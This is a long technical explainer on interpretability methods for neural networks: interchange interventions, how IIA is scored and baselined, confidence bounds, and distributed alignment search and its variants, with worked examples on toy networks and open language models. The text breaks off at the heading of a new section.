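Wider networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of alignments rose from 8 to 3,700 and that of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment. Training a network on several gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

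The gap between about 10 alignments and 107,000 readings is encouraging for interchange interventions, because only the search that starts from algorithms uses swaps, while a circuit reading just has to fit the values that neurons take on ordinary inputs. For example, one neuron in an XOR network has a value that is highest on (0, 0), lower when a single input is 1, and lowest on (1, 1). With a high threshold, the neuron can be read as "neither input is 1", and with a low threshold, as "not both inputs are 1". Both readings count, and the number of possible readings multiplies across neurons.

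The surviving algorithms can also be more alike than their number suggests. For one XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 12 alignments that passed, which cover four formulas. One formula computes "A or B" and "not both", and outputs 1 if both results are true. Another computes "neither" and "both", and outputs 1 if both results are false. These two formulas use the same neurons and differ only in which value is called 0 and which 1. The other two are related in the same way, but check "A or B" a second time. In all 12 alignments, one neuron in the first layer distinguishes "both" from "not both", and the other two distinguish "A or B" from "neither". The real uncertainty is which copy of "A or B" matters and whether the network checks it twice.

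### Whether uniqueness matters

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. For prediction or control, several explanations may serve equally well. If a unique explanation is required, current criteria are too weak, and choosing the simplest candidate did not single one out in these experiments. The researchers suggest stricter criteria, such as accounting for every state of the network and justifying whatever an explanation omits. Even these might not guarantee a unique explanation, since the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

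*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues against assuming that a network has a single natural decomposition regardless of what someone wants to explain, and recommends combining models that serve different aims. That seems right for descriptions at different levels of detail, but it doesn't fully answer Méloux and colleagues, who found conflicts even when they held the aim and the kind of description fixed. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that very flexible alignment maps make the problem worse.

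Non-uniqueness is also a practical problem when someone has to rely on one explanation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) considers explanations that a company files with a regulator. It varies seven defensible analysis choices and concludes that circuit-level evidence is not robust to these changes.

### When two explanations are equivalent

Counting explanations requires a rule for when two are the same. Sun and Toneva propose that two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this rule, the XOR formulas that differ only in the names of their values are equivalent. The left-only model and the model with both equalities are not, because some networks implement the left-only model but not the other.

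Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples. They make variants of each network that should preserve its algorithm, for example by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They measure how close two networks are by how well a linear function converts one's hidden states into the other's. If two networks use the same algorithm, each should be no closer to its own variants than to the other network. The score is 1 when the two distances are indistinguishable and 0 when a network is always closer to its own variants.

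They tried this on networks that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, using six known algorithms, four that sort the numbers and two that count them, with 100 variants of each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The method can therefore show that two networks work differently before anyone has described either algorithm, but it can't describe the algorithms.

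Different circuits in language models are often equivalent in a looser sense. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five open language models in the Pythia family, for a task that requires copying a token from earlier in the text. Circuits found with rare tokens looked different from those found with common ones, but connections specific to one token-frequency band also helped on the others, and hidden states could be swapped between bands. The same tests did detect a difference in small networks trained to use two separate rules.

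Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found similar redundancy among individual neurons. The model had to answer two-step questions, such as one that goes from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. Yavuz took the values of 12 neurons from a run on the first step alone and inserted them into a run on the full question, which often changed the model's preferred answer from "Paris" to "France". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. The neurons' effects roughly add up, so a group whose combined effect is larger than necessary can be split into smaller groups that each change the answer. The redundancy therefore probably doesn't mean that the model has two algorithms. Separate subsets were also more common when the model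 only weakly preferred the correct answer, which fits this explanation.

### Choosing rivals

A few rules follow for anyone designing a test:

- Include dull alternatives. The location may hold a copy of one input, the complete answer or nothing that the network uses.
- Work out each rival's predictions before running any swaps, and construct pairs on which they disagree. Random sampling may miss the useful ones. If the objects are random vectors, a source will practically never start with the base's second object.
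- For any variable that summarises other quantities, add a rival in which the location stores those quantities separately, and try to split the encoding.
- Discard rivals that differ only in the names of their values. If one model is another with a variable removed, test the extra variable on its own.
- Look for rivals that agree on the test inputs but not on new ones. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention a task that asks whether a price lies between two numbers. A network that really compares the numbers should still succeed when the price is in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira, while one that relies on a familiar format may fail.

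## Swapping hidden states and scoring the result

Once the high-level model and its rivals are written down, the experiment is a short loop. To test whether a location L in the network holds a variable X, a program does the following for each pair of a base input b and a source input s:

1. Compute the counterfactual label by running the high-level model on b with X set to its value on s.
2. Run the network on s and store a copy of the activations at L.
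3. Run the network on b, overwriting the activations at L with the stored copy.
4. Translate the network's output into the high-level model's terms, for example by reading any number above a threshold as "true". Record 1 if it equals the label and 0 if it doesn't.

IIA is the average of these records. Write N(b; L ← s) for the network's translated output after the swap and H(b; X ← s) for the label. Over a set D of pairs,

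IIA = (1/|D|) Σ 1[N(b; L ← s) = H(b; X ← s)], summed over all (b, s) in D

where 1[…] is 1 if the equation inside holds and 0 otherwise. With k variables, each has its own location and its own source:

IIA = (1/|D|) Σ 1[N(b; L₁ ← s₁, …, L_k ← s_k) = H(b; X₁ ← s₁, …, X_k ← s_k)], summed over all (b, s₁, …, s_k) in D

A task with m possible inputs has m^(k+1) such combinations, so most experiments sample them.

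Two checks catch many coding errors. If the source and base are the same, the swap must leave the output unchanged. If the program replaces a layer's hidden states at every token, the output must match the source's. In a language model, L usually includes a token position, and the right position can vary between prompts. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore lets L depend on the prompt. In a multiple-choice question, for instance, L can include the position of the correct option's letter.

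### A network with only 16 pairs

Geiger and colleagues introduced DAS with a network that outputs true only if both of its inputs are 1. It resembles the rotated network described earlier, but the rotation goes the other way:

- h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°
- h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°
- the output is true if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
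| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.28 | false |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | false |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | true |

The high-level model copies the inputs into two variables, V₁ = x₁ and V₂ = x₂, and outputs "V₁ and V₂". An obvious alignment matches h₁ to V₁ and h₂ to V₂. Geiger and colleagues reject this alignment by showing one swap that fails. Four inputs give only 16 pairs, so the full score is easy to work out by hand.

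Swapping one neuron produces a hidden state with h₁ from one input and h₂ from another. The table below gives h₁ + h₂ for every such state.

| | h₁ from (0, 0) | h₁ from (1, 0) | h₁ from (0, 1) | h₁ from (1, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h₂ from (0, 0) | 0 | 0.94 | −0.34 | 0.60 |
| h₂ from (1, 0) | 0.34 | 1.28 | 0 | 0.94 |
| h₂ from (0, 1) | 0.94 | 1.88 | 0.60 | 1.54 |
| h₂ from (1, 1) | 1.28 | 2.22 | 0.94 | 1.88 |

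The label is true when the input that supplies h₁ has x₁ = 1 and the input that supplies h₂ has x₂ = 1. That holds for four mixtures, with sums of 1.88, 1.54, 2.22 and 1.88. The sum of 1.54 is below the threshold, so the network wrongly outputs false for that mixture. Its output matches the label for the other 15 mixtures.

The failure occurs when h₁ comes from (1, 1) and h₂ from (0, 1). On an ordinary run with (1, 1), x₂ lowers h₁ by 0.34 and x₁ raises h₂ by 0.34, so the two effects cancel. In the mixed run, h₁ is still lowered, but h₂ is not raised because it comes from an input where x₁ = 0, so the reduction is not cancelled.

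Both neurons therefore score 15/16, or 94%, and both fail on the same hidden state. When h₁ is swapped, the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). V₁ goes from 0 to 1, so the output should change from false to true, but it stays false. When h₂ is swapped, the base is (1, 1) and the source is (0, 1). V₂ is 1 in both, so the output should stay true, but it changes to false.

A pair is output-changing if the high-level model predicts that the swap will change the output. Each variable has four such pairs, and scoring them separately from the other pairs distinguishes the two neurons. The table also includes two controls, one that replaces both neurons together and one that replaces nothing.

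| What the program replaces | All 16 pairs | 4 output-changing pairs | 12 other pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h₁, to move V₁ | 15/16 | 3/4 | 12/12 |
| h₂, to move V₂ | 15/16 | 4/4 | 11/12 |
| Both neurons, to move either variable alone | 12/16 | 3/4 | 9/12 |
| Nothing | 12/16 | 0/4 | 12/12 |

Scoring only one kind of pair can hide an error. The output-changing pairs alone would give h₂ a perfect score, and they can't distinguish h₁ from replacing the whole hidden state. The other pairs alone would give a perfect score to h₁ and to doing nothing, so a report should include both scores. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues used only output-changing pairs to calculate success rates for different locations in BERT. This rules out locations with no effect but misses errors like that of h₂. Rotating the hidden state back by 20 degrees before the swap fixes both alignments.

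### Which pairs go into the average

Because the two kinds of pair can have different scores, the overall score depends on the proportion of each kind in the sample. If half of the sampled pairs were output-changing instead of a quarter, h₁'s score would drop from 94% to 88% and h₂'s would rise to 96%, even though the network would be the same.

Mueller and colleagues warn that simple sampling of pairs can leave out crucial cases, so they set the mix of pairs for each task. One task asks about a city's country, continent or language. Half of its base prompts ask about the attribute that the swap moves, so the answer should change to the source's. The others ask about another attribute, so the answer should stay the same. In the addition task, the swapped variable is whether the units digits produce a carry. The swap should change the answer for only about half of random pairs, so the benchmark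 adds pairs for which it always should. For example, with 17 + 75 as the base and 11 + 71 as the source, removing the carry should change the answer from 92 to 82.

The split matters in language models too. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) tested the benchmark's multiple-choice task on Google's small Gemma-2 2B model. The variable is the position of the correct option. If the base labels its options X, C, P and A and the correct one is second, the model answers C. Swapping in the position from a source whose correct option is fourth should change the answer to A. Muratore and Mathis compared DAS with their method, which learns the alignment from the model's own answers.

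| What differs between base and source | Should the answer change? | DAS | Muratore and Mathis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position of the correct option | yes | 100% | 100% |
| Option labels | no | 89.5% | 91.4% |
| Both | yes | 85.6% | 79.3% |
| Average | | 91.7% | 90.2% |

Both alignments change the answer in about a tenth of the swaps that should preserve it. The averages are close, but the methods differ by six points when position and labels both change. These pairs are the hardest because copying the source's answer would give the wrong letter.

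Most studies also discard pairs if the network answers the base or the source incorrectly. Without this filter, a mismatch could reflect an ordinary mistake instead of a bad alignment. But the filter can remove many pairs. Gemma-2 2B answers 65% of the benchmark's addition questions correctly, so if its errors were independent, only about 42% of random pairs would remain. The filtered score describes only how the model reaches correct answers, not how it makes mistakes.

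Muratore and Mathis show that filtering out pairs the model gets wrong can hide differences between alignments. On school science questions, they trained one alignment to reproduce the model's own answer probabilities and another to produce the correct answers. The two scored about the same on the benchmark's filtered pairs, 70.0% and 71.5%. But on 111 pairs in which the model got the source question wrong, the swap transferred the model's wrong answer in 86% of cases with the first alignment and 72% with the second. A researcher who wants to explain the model's errors should therefore keep such pairs and use the model's own answer to the source question as the value to transfer.

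### Chance level and baselines

How good an IIA of 80% is depends on what a useless alignment would score. The simplest baseline leaves the hidden state unchanged and is counted as correct on every pair that isn't output-changing. On the multiple-choice task this gives 33%, because the pairs in one of the three equally weighted groups differ only in their labels. On the addition task it should give about 25%, and Muratore and Mathis measured 26% when swapping a randomly chosen part of the hidden state. DAS averaged 31% across the layers of Gemma-2 on that task, which Mueller and colleagues describe as chance performance.

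The baseline can even be 100%. A much-studied task asks GPT-2 to complete sentences like "When Mary and John sat down, John passed the salt to", where the answer is the name that occurs only once. The benchmark has one variable for the position of the repeated name and another for which name it is. Muratore and Mathis report these scores:

| What the program replaces | IIA for the name's position | IIA for the name's identity |
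| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 33.3% | 100% |
| A random part of the state | 40.5% | 99.4% |
| The whole state at the chosen location | 77.2% | 95.7% |
| The part found by DAS | 79.0% | 98.8% |

Swapping the name's identity should not change which name the model outputs, so the 98.8% in the last column is not evidence. In the middle column, DAS scores far above doing nothing but less than two points above replacing the whole state. This supports the claim that the location matters, but it is little evidence that DAS has isolated the variable within that location.

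Swapping the whole state, swapping a random part of the same size, and searching over groups of ordinary neurons all take little compute. In the hierarchical equality experiment, Geiger and colleagues balanced the labels, so guessing scores 50%. For the model with both equalities, the best group of neurons scored 60% and DAS scored 100%. Without the neuron result, a reader could not tell whether the learned rotation was needed.

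### What counts as a match

Under IIA, a swap that moves the network most of the way towards the predicted answer scores 0, the same as a swap with no effect. Many studies therefore also measure logits, the scores that a language model assigns to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities.

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, used both kinds of measure to study how Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, picks the larger of two numbers. When they moved activations from a prompt with 60 and 10 into a prompt with 3 and 10, successful swaps made the model answer 3. It had taken over the position of the larger number, not the number itself. They therefore measured the logit difference, LD, between the smaller and the larger number in the base prompt, and computed

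recovery = (LD after the swap − LD on the base) / (LD on the source − LD on the base)

Recovery is 0 if the swap has no effect on this difference and 1 if it moves the difference to its level on the source. Recovery can rank locations even when swaps there rarely change the answer, and Hindupur and colleagues used it to pick out one attention head from a layer. The denominator gives only a rough scale, though, so a recovery of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of swaps succeed.

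Partial measures are also useful when a test fails, because a score of zero doesn't show whether the swaps had any effect. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) describes 384 swaps in a model that processes images and text, none of which produced the predicted answer. Thirteen answers did change, and the original answers became less probable on average, but the probability of the predicted answers did not clearly increase. The swaps therefore disturbed the computation without transferring the hypothesised state.

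To score the answer, researchers can let the model write freely and require the exact answer, or they can compare only the candidate answers and see which one the model gives a higher probability. For the carry in addition, the candidates are the sums with and without the carry, such as 75 and 65 for 47 + 28. At one layer of Gemma-2, the same alignment scored 46% with free writing and 71% when Muratore and Mathis compared only the two candidates, where random guessing would score 50%. The swap often changed which candidate was more probable, but the model then wrote a third number. The lower figure seems the better one to emphasize, since the high-level model predicts the network's output, not just which of two answers is more probable.

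Scoring only the first token is a milder shortcut. Qwen writes numbers one digit at a time, so Hindupur and colleagues used only pairs of two-digit numbers whose first digits differ, about 90% of all two-digit pairs. They got very similar scores when they checked the whole number.

### Scoring on new pairs

If a researcher uses a set of pairs to search for the best location or train an alignment, the score on those pairs is biased upwards. Geiger and colleagues set aside test pairs, but the 100% scores in their DAS results come from the training pairs, and each is the best of three runs. This bias hardly matters for hierarchical equality, because they trained on 640,000 examples and the rotation acts on at most 32 neurons. In BERT, a rotation of a 768-number hidden state has about 295,000 free parameters, and they had between 10,000 and 24,000 training examples, so a score on new pairs would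 be more convincing. Mueller and colleagues keep one test set private so that nobody can tune a method to it.

### How certain is the score?

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that relying on unstable point estimates can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety. An IIA computed from a sample is such an estimate. If the experimenter draws n pairs independently and decides on n in advance, a result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true score is within

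√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the measured one. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. A thousand pairs then give a margin of 4.3 percentage points, and a margin of one point takes more than 18,000 pairs. The formula is cautious because it allows for the most variable results possible. Intervals designed for proportions, such as the Wilson interval, are narrower when the score is near 0% or 100%.

Muratore and Mathis used 122 test pairs for the multiple-choice task. The Wilson interval for a score of 91% on that many pairs runs from about 85% to 95%, so the difference between 91.7% and 90.2% means little. Their margins are below one point, but these measure how much the score varies when they retrain the alignment and test it on the same pairs, not how much it would vary with different test pairs.

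All of this assumes that the pairs are independent, but many experiments reuse inputs across pairs. A thousand inputs make a million ordered pairs, and each input appears in about 2,000 of them. If the thousand inputs are all the task's possible inputs, as in the three-digit addition example, there is no sampling error. If they are only a sample, the million swaps provide much less information than a million independent swaps would.

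The 384 failed swaps in *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* came from only 16 pairs, each tested at 24 locations. With no successes, the 95% upper limit on the success rate would be 0.8% for 384 independent trials, but 17% for 16. The paper notes that its swaps are not independent problems, yet it gives an interval of 0 to 0 for the success rate. Resampling the results would also produce that interval, since every resample of a set with no successes has none.

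A better approach is to resample whole groups of related swaps. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) treats each distinct pair of inputs as one unit, keeps reversed versions of the same question together, and resamples these units 1,000 times. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), one results table is based on 1.62 million trials, so its Wilson intervals are tiny. But the trials involve only ten source positions, so the study also resamples the positions. Its main comparisons hold with both kinds of interval.

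When many locations are searched, the best score is probably partly luck. The simplest correction is to divide δ by the number of locations. BERT computes 240 hidden states for a 20-token sentence, so searching all of them widens the margin with 1,000 pairs from 4.3 to 6.8 points. The correction is unnecessary if the location is chosen on one set of pairs and scored on another.

### Bounds for tests chosen along the way

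Researchers often look at the score while an experiment is running, stop when it seems good enough, or run more swaps of a kind that has just failed. Each look adds another chance of error, so an ordinary 95% interval no longer has a 95% guarantee. To address this, Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity* defines the score as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions, then gives bounds that hold at every sample size simultaneously.

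One way to get such bounds is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error among all possible looks. The look after n swaps gets a share of 6/(π²n²), and these shares add up to 1. The first look uses 3.04 of the 5 percentage points, and the second uses 0.76. After 1,000 swaps the margin is 9.5 points instead of 4.3, but the researcher can look after any swap and stop at any time.

Choosing swaps adaptively requires another correction. Suppose one kind of swap makes up 1% of the stated distribution but seems to cause failures, so the researcher wants to test it more. Asiaee's method might draw 70% of swaps from the stated distribution and 30% from a second distribution that the researcher can keep revising. If half of the swaps in the second distribution are of the suspicious kind, that kind's overall share rises to 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 50% = 15.7%. Each swap of this kind then gets a weight of 1/15.7,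 about 0.06, which restores its original influence on the average. No swap can have a weight above 1/0.7, about 1.43, so no single result can dominate the average. The researcher may use all past results to choose the next swap, but must choose it before seeing its outcome.

These margins are wide, so Asiaee also uses a tighter method based on betting. For each possible value m of the true score, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the results will differ from m on average. If m is the true score, the game is fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The method therefore rules out every m for which the gambler reaches 20 units. When the results vary little, as they do for a score near 100%, the gambler gets there quickly for wrong values of m.

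Asiaee tested this on simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits and on circuits that other researchers had found in GPT-2 for the repeated-name task. A circuit's score is the share of the model's normal logit difference that the circuit's attention heads restore.

| Claim | Measured score | Tests needed with Hoeffding bounds | Tests needed with betting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
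| Digit network: IIA at least 90% | 99.0% | 1,141 | 64 |
| Digit network: IIA at least 95% | 99.0% | 6,888 | 252 |
| GPT-2 circuit: recovery at least 90% | 97.2% | 1,875 | 102 |
| GPT-2 circuit: recovery at least 95% | 97.2% | more than 2,000 | 357 |

Both kinds of bound contained the true score at least as often as guaranteed in 500 simulated experiments per setting, including some with a check after every ten swaps.

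The choice of interventions mattered far more than the choice of bound. The 99.0% comes from swaps in which each retained neuron had a 10% chance of being replaced. With a 50% chance, the same simplified network scored 69%, and none of the real simplifications reached 90%. One simplification at the 50% setting agreed with the original network on 67% of outputs but scored 58% on a measure that compares the full output probabilities, although the measures gave similar results with milder swaps. A certificate of "at least 95%" therefore means little unless it specifies the swaps.

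Adaptive sampling did not reduce the number of swaps needed in these experiments. To show that a poor simplification had an IIA below 70%, random sampling took a median of 88 swaps and sampling guided by past failures took 118. To show that a good simplification had an IIA above 90%, random sampling took a median of 1,217 swaps and guided sampling took 3,800. With only five runs per method, the smaller of these differences could be chance. The adaptive bounds are useful because they let a researcher look for failures and still report a valid score for the original distribution.

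## Learning where a variable is encoded

In the network with 16 pairs, each neuron scored only 15/16 because it holds a mixture of both inputs. Rotating the hidden state by −20 degrees turns (h₁, h₂) back into (x₁, x₂). The table shows the swap that failed for h₁, repeated in the rotated coordinates.

| Step | Base (0, 1) | Source (1, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden state | (−0.34, 0.94) | (0.60, 1.28) |
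| Rotate by −20° | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Copy the first coordinate from source to base | (1, 1) | |
| Rotate by +20° | (0.60, 1.28) | |

The two neurons now sum to 1.88, above the threshold of 1.8, so the output changes to true, as the high-level model predicts. The swap that failed for h₂ also works. Its base (1, 1) and source (0, 1) both have 1 as their second coordinate, so the output stays true. In these coordinates, any mixture of two inputs is one of the four ordinary inputs, which the network handles correctly. Both variables therefore score 16/16.

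The correct angle was easy to find in this example because the weights contain it. In a trained network, nobody knows the rotation in advance, and a hidden state with hundreds of numbers can be rotated in far more ways than one with two. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds a rotation by gradient descent.

### Swapping along directions

The operation in the table is a distributed interchange intervention. Let h_b be the base's hidden state at some location, and h₁, …, h_n the states there for n sources, one for each variable. The rotation is an orthogonal matrix R, which preserves lengths and angles. The rotated coordinates are divided into groups 0 to n, and P_j is the operation that keeps the coordinates in group j and sets the others to 0. The new state is

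h_new = R⁻¹(P₀Rh_b + P₁Rh₁ + … + P_nRh_n)

Group 0 keeps its base values, and every other group takes its values from its own source. If R leaves the state unrotated, the intervention is an ordinary swap of neuron values. With a single source and all coordinates in group 1, the intervention replaces the whole state with the source's.

For one variable there is a shorter form that needs only the directions being swapped. If W is a matrix whose rows are k perpendicular directions of length 1, and h_s is the source's state, then

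h_new = h_b + Wᵀ(Wh_s − Wh_b)

In the small network, the direction for V₁ is (0.94, 0.34). The base's state has value 0 along this direction and the source's has value 1, so the swap adds (0.94, 0.34) to (−0.34, 0.94) and gives (0.60, 1.28) again. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses the formula with one direction per variable to study sentence structure in several languages.

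When k is more than 1, the search identifies only a subspace (the set of all linear combinations of the k directions). Rotating the directions within that subspace changes W but leaves WᵀW, and therefore the swap, the same, so the individual directions have no meaning of their own.

### How the search works

DAS combines this operation with the counterfactual labels that the high-level model supplies:

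1. Freeze the network and the high-level model, so that only the rotation can change.
2. Choose a layer, a token if the network is a language model, and the number of coordinates k for each variable.
3. Sample base and source inputs, and compute their counterfactual labels. If the high-level model has two variables, include examples that swap one of them and examples that swap both from different sources.
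4. Start from a random rotation. Run the network on the sources and save their states, then run it on the base with the distributed swap.
5. Compute the loss, which is the cross-entropy between the network's output and the label. Adjust R slightly to reduce it, keeping R orthogonal, and repeat with new examples.
6. Measure IIA on pairs that the search did not use. Repeat the search for other layers, tokens and values of k.

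The cross-entropy for one example is −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the counterfactual label. It is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.3 when p is 0.1.

Gradient descent cannot maximise IIA directly, because IIA changes only when an output crosses a threshold. Rotating the small network's state by only −10 degrees, rather than −20, raises the sum in the failed swap from 1.54 to 1.74. This is still below the threshold of 1.8, so IIA stays at 15/16 even though the angle has improved. A loss based on probabilities does fall for that swap. Every angle between about −14 and −23 degrees gives 16/16, so a perfect IIA doesn't determine the exact direction.

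Geiger and colleagues kept R orthogonal during the search so that R would rotate the state without stretching it. They noted that any invertible function would work in principle.

The size of R limits where DAS can search. A matrix for a state of 512 numbers has about 262,000 entries, and one that rotated all the token states in a BERT layer together would have about 15.4 billion. With the shorter formula, finding two directions in a state of 512 numbers requires learning only 1,024 numbers. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark that tests whether methods can separate facts about the same entity, uses this version of DAS.

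### The first experiment: equality

Geiger and colleagues first applied DAS to hierarchical equality. They trained networks with three hidden layers until they answered perfectly, even for objects that had not appeared in training. They then looked for each of their three high-level models at each layer. These are the IIA scores for a network with 16 neurons per layer and eight directions per variable, along with two neuron baselines:

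| High-level model and search | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both equalities, DAS | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Left equality only, DAS | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| First object copied, DAS | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Both equalities, best group of adjacent neurons | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Both equalities, neurons nearest to a learned rotation | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

The first layer encodes both equalities, and a single direction for each was enough to reach 0.88, where chance is 0.50. The score falls to chance by the third layer, probably because the network has by then combined the two equalities into its answer and no part of the state holds either one separately.

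The 0.90 for the left equality is odd, because the left-only model is a weaker hypothesis than the model with both equalities. The directions that carry the left equality in the first row should work just as well in the second. A rotation that scores close to 1.00 must therefore exist, and the search missed it. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) warn in *Interpretability at Scale* that a failure to find an alignment could easily be due to the search algorithm. Running DAS from several random starting points helps.

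The neuron baselines are weaker than they may look. The first tried only groups of adjacent neurons, 32 groups in all. Testing every group of 16 neurons in a 32-neuron layer would mean about 600 million tests, which would take 19 years at one second each. DAS took about eight minutes. The second baseline rounds the learned rotation by matching each coordinate to the neuron that contributes most to it.

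Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) later got much better results with individual neurons in *PLOT*. They trained similar networks and searched for combinations of neurons from all three layers. These combinations scored 99.3% on new pairs, compared with 99.7% for DAS, which suggests that the score of 0.60 partly reflects a narrow search. But their method doesn't perform plain swaps, because it can move a neuron part of the way to its source value or past it. For example, a neuron with a value of 2 on the base and 5 on the source might be set to 8. The result shows that changing a few neurons can control the output as the algorithm predicts, which is a weaker claim than that those neurons encode the two equalities.

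### The second experiment: entailment

In the second experiment, Geiger and colleagues used BERT again, on the task with sentence pairs that differ in one word. The high-level model has one variable for whether the sentences contain "not" and another for whether the differing word in the first sentence entails the one in the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". BERT's input starts with a marker token, and BERT computes the answer from that token's final state, so they searched only that token's states, each a vector of 768 numbers.

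| Directions per variable | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 128 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 256 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

The nearest neuron alignment scored 0.51, so the two variables are spread across many neurons.

The "entailment" directions that score perfectly at layer 9 split into representations of the two words' identities, unlike the equality encoding. BERT may therefore compare the words only in a later layer.

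### Choosing a variant

Later methods learn different parts of the alignment. The counts below assume a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, as in the 7-billion-parameter model that Wu and colleagues studied.

| Method | What it finds | Numbers to learn | Where it suits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAS | k directions at a chosen location | 4,096 × k | few candidate locations and a rough idea of k |
| Boundless DAS | directions and how many to use | about 16.8 million | unknown k and plenty of pairs |
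| Learned mask | which neurons, or other fixed coordinates, to swap | 4,096 | few pairs, or a question about neurons themselves |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | which ready-made features to swap | one per feature | a good autoencoder already exists |
| HyperDAS | tokens and directions for each prompt | a second network | the location varies between prompts |
| PLOT | which locations are worth searching | none by gradient descent | many candidate locations |

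#### Learning the size

For a state of 1,024 numbers, ordinary DAS would in principle need a separate run for every k from 1 to 1,024. Researchers try a few values instead and may miss the right one. Boundless DAS, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns a full rotation and two boundaries, b₁ and b₂. It swaps the coordinates that lie between them. A hard boundary would give gradient descent nothing to work with, so during training each coordinate i gets a weight between 0 and 1:

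m_i = σ((i − b₁)/β) × σ((b₂ − i)/β)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and β controls how gradual the boundary is. A coordinate with a weight of 0.73 takes 73% of its value from the source and 27% from the base.

Suppose that b₂ is 10 and b₁ is far below it. When β is 2, coordinate 8 has weight 0.73 and coordinate 12 has weight 0.27. When β is 0.1, the weights are practically 1 and 0. Boundless DAS lowers β during training and then rounds the weights for the final test, so the reported IIA comes from full swaps.

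The published loss has no term that favours a small subspace, so the method can learn a large one. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), the learned boundary for one variable covered about 15% of the dimensions. The resulting subspace was spread much more evenly over the model's attention heads than the one from ordinary DAS, although the two methods scored about the same on that variable. A researcher who wants the smallest sufficient subspace should therefore compare the result with DAS at a few small, fixed sizes. Both versions are still used, for example in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026).

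#### Masks and ready-made features

Masking keeps the original coordinates and learns which of them to swap. Each coordinate has a weight m_i, and during training the coordinate's value is (1 − m_i) times the base value plus m_i times the source value. The loss rewards the counterfactual label and penalises the sum of the weights, so a coordinate stays in the mask only if swapping it helps produce that label enough to outweigh the penalty. As with Boundless DAS, the final test uses weights rounded to 0 or 1.

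A mask has few numbers to learn, so it can work with little data. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) trains each mask on only 80 examples. Its coordinates are directions given by the singular vectors of the model's activations, which it computes without labels. Mueller and colleagues found that masks over plain neurons are a strong baseline for DAS. If such a mask does as well as DAS on the same new pairs, the learned rotation has not added much.

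A sparse autoencoder supplies a different set of coordinates. This small network converts a hidden state into a longer list of features, most of them 0 for any given input, and then reconstructs the state from the list. The autoencoder in *RAVEL* turns 4,096 numbers into 16,384 features. It learns these features from ordinary text without using the hypothesis, so the features can't be tailored to fit it, although the choice of which features to use still can be.

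The reconstruction is never perfect, so even a swap between identical inputs alters the hidden state. *RAVEL* notes that a larger reconstruction error makes the method less faithful to the network. One way to reduce the problem is to decode the features before and after the swap and add only the difference to the original state.

#### Teaching the search what to leave alone

The choice of training pairs can matter as much as the choice of method. In *RAVEL*'s task about city attributes, suppose the base prompt is about Paris and the source prompt is about Tokyo. Swapping the country should change the answer to "Japan" if the prompt asks for the country, but leave it as "Europe" if the prompt asks for the continent.

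If every training pair asks about the country, nothing discourages DAS from moving the continent too. The multi-task version of DAS adds pairs in which the answer should stay the same:

loss = loss on the target attribute + average loss on the other attributes

On prompts with new wording, this raised the benchmark's score from 57% to 66% for Llama 2, an open language model from Meta. The score averages results on swaps that should change the answer and swaps that should preserve it, so the extra pairs train directly for what the score measures.

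#### Letting another network choose the location

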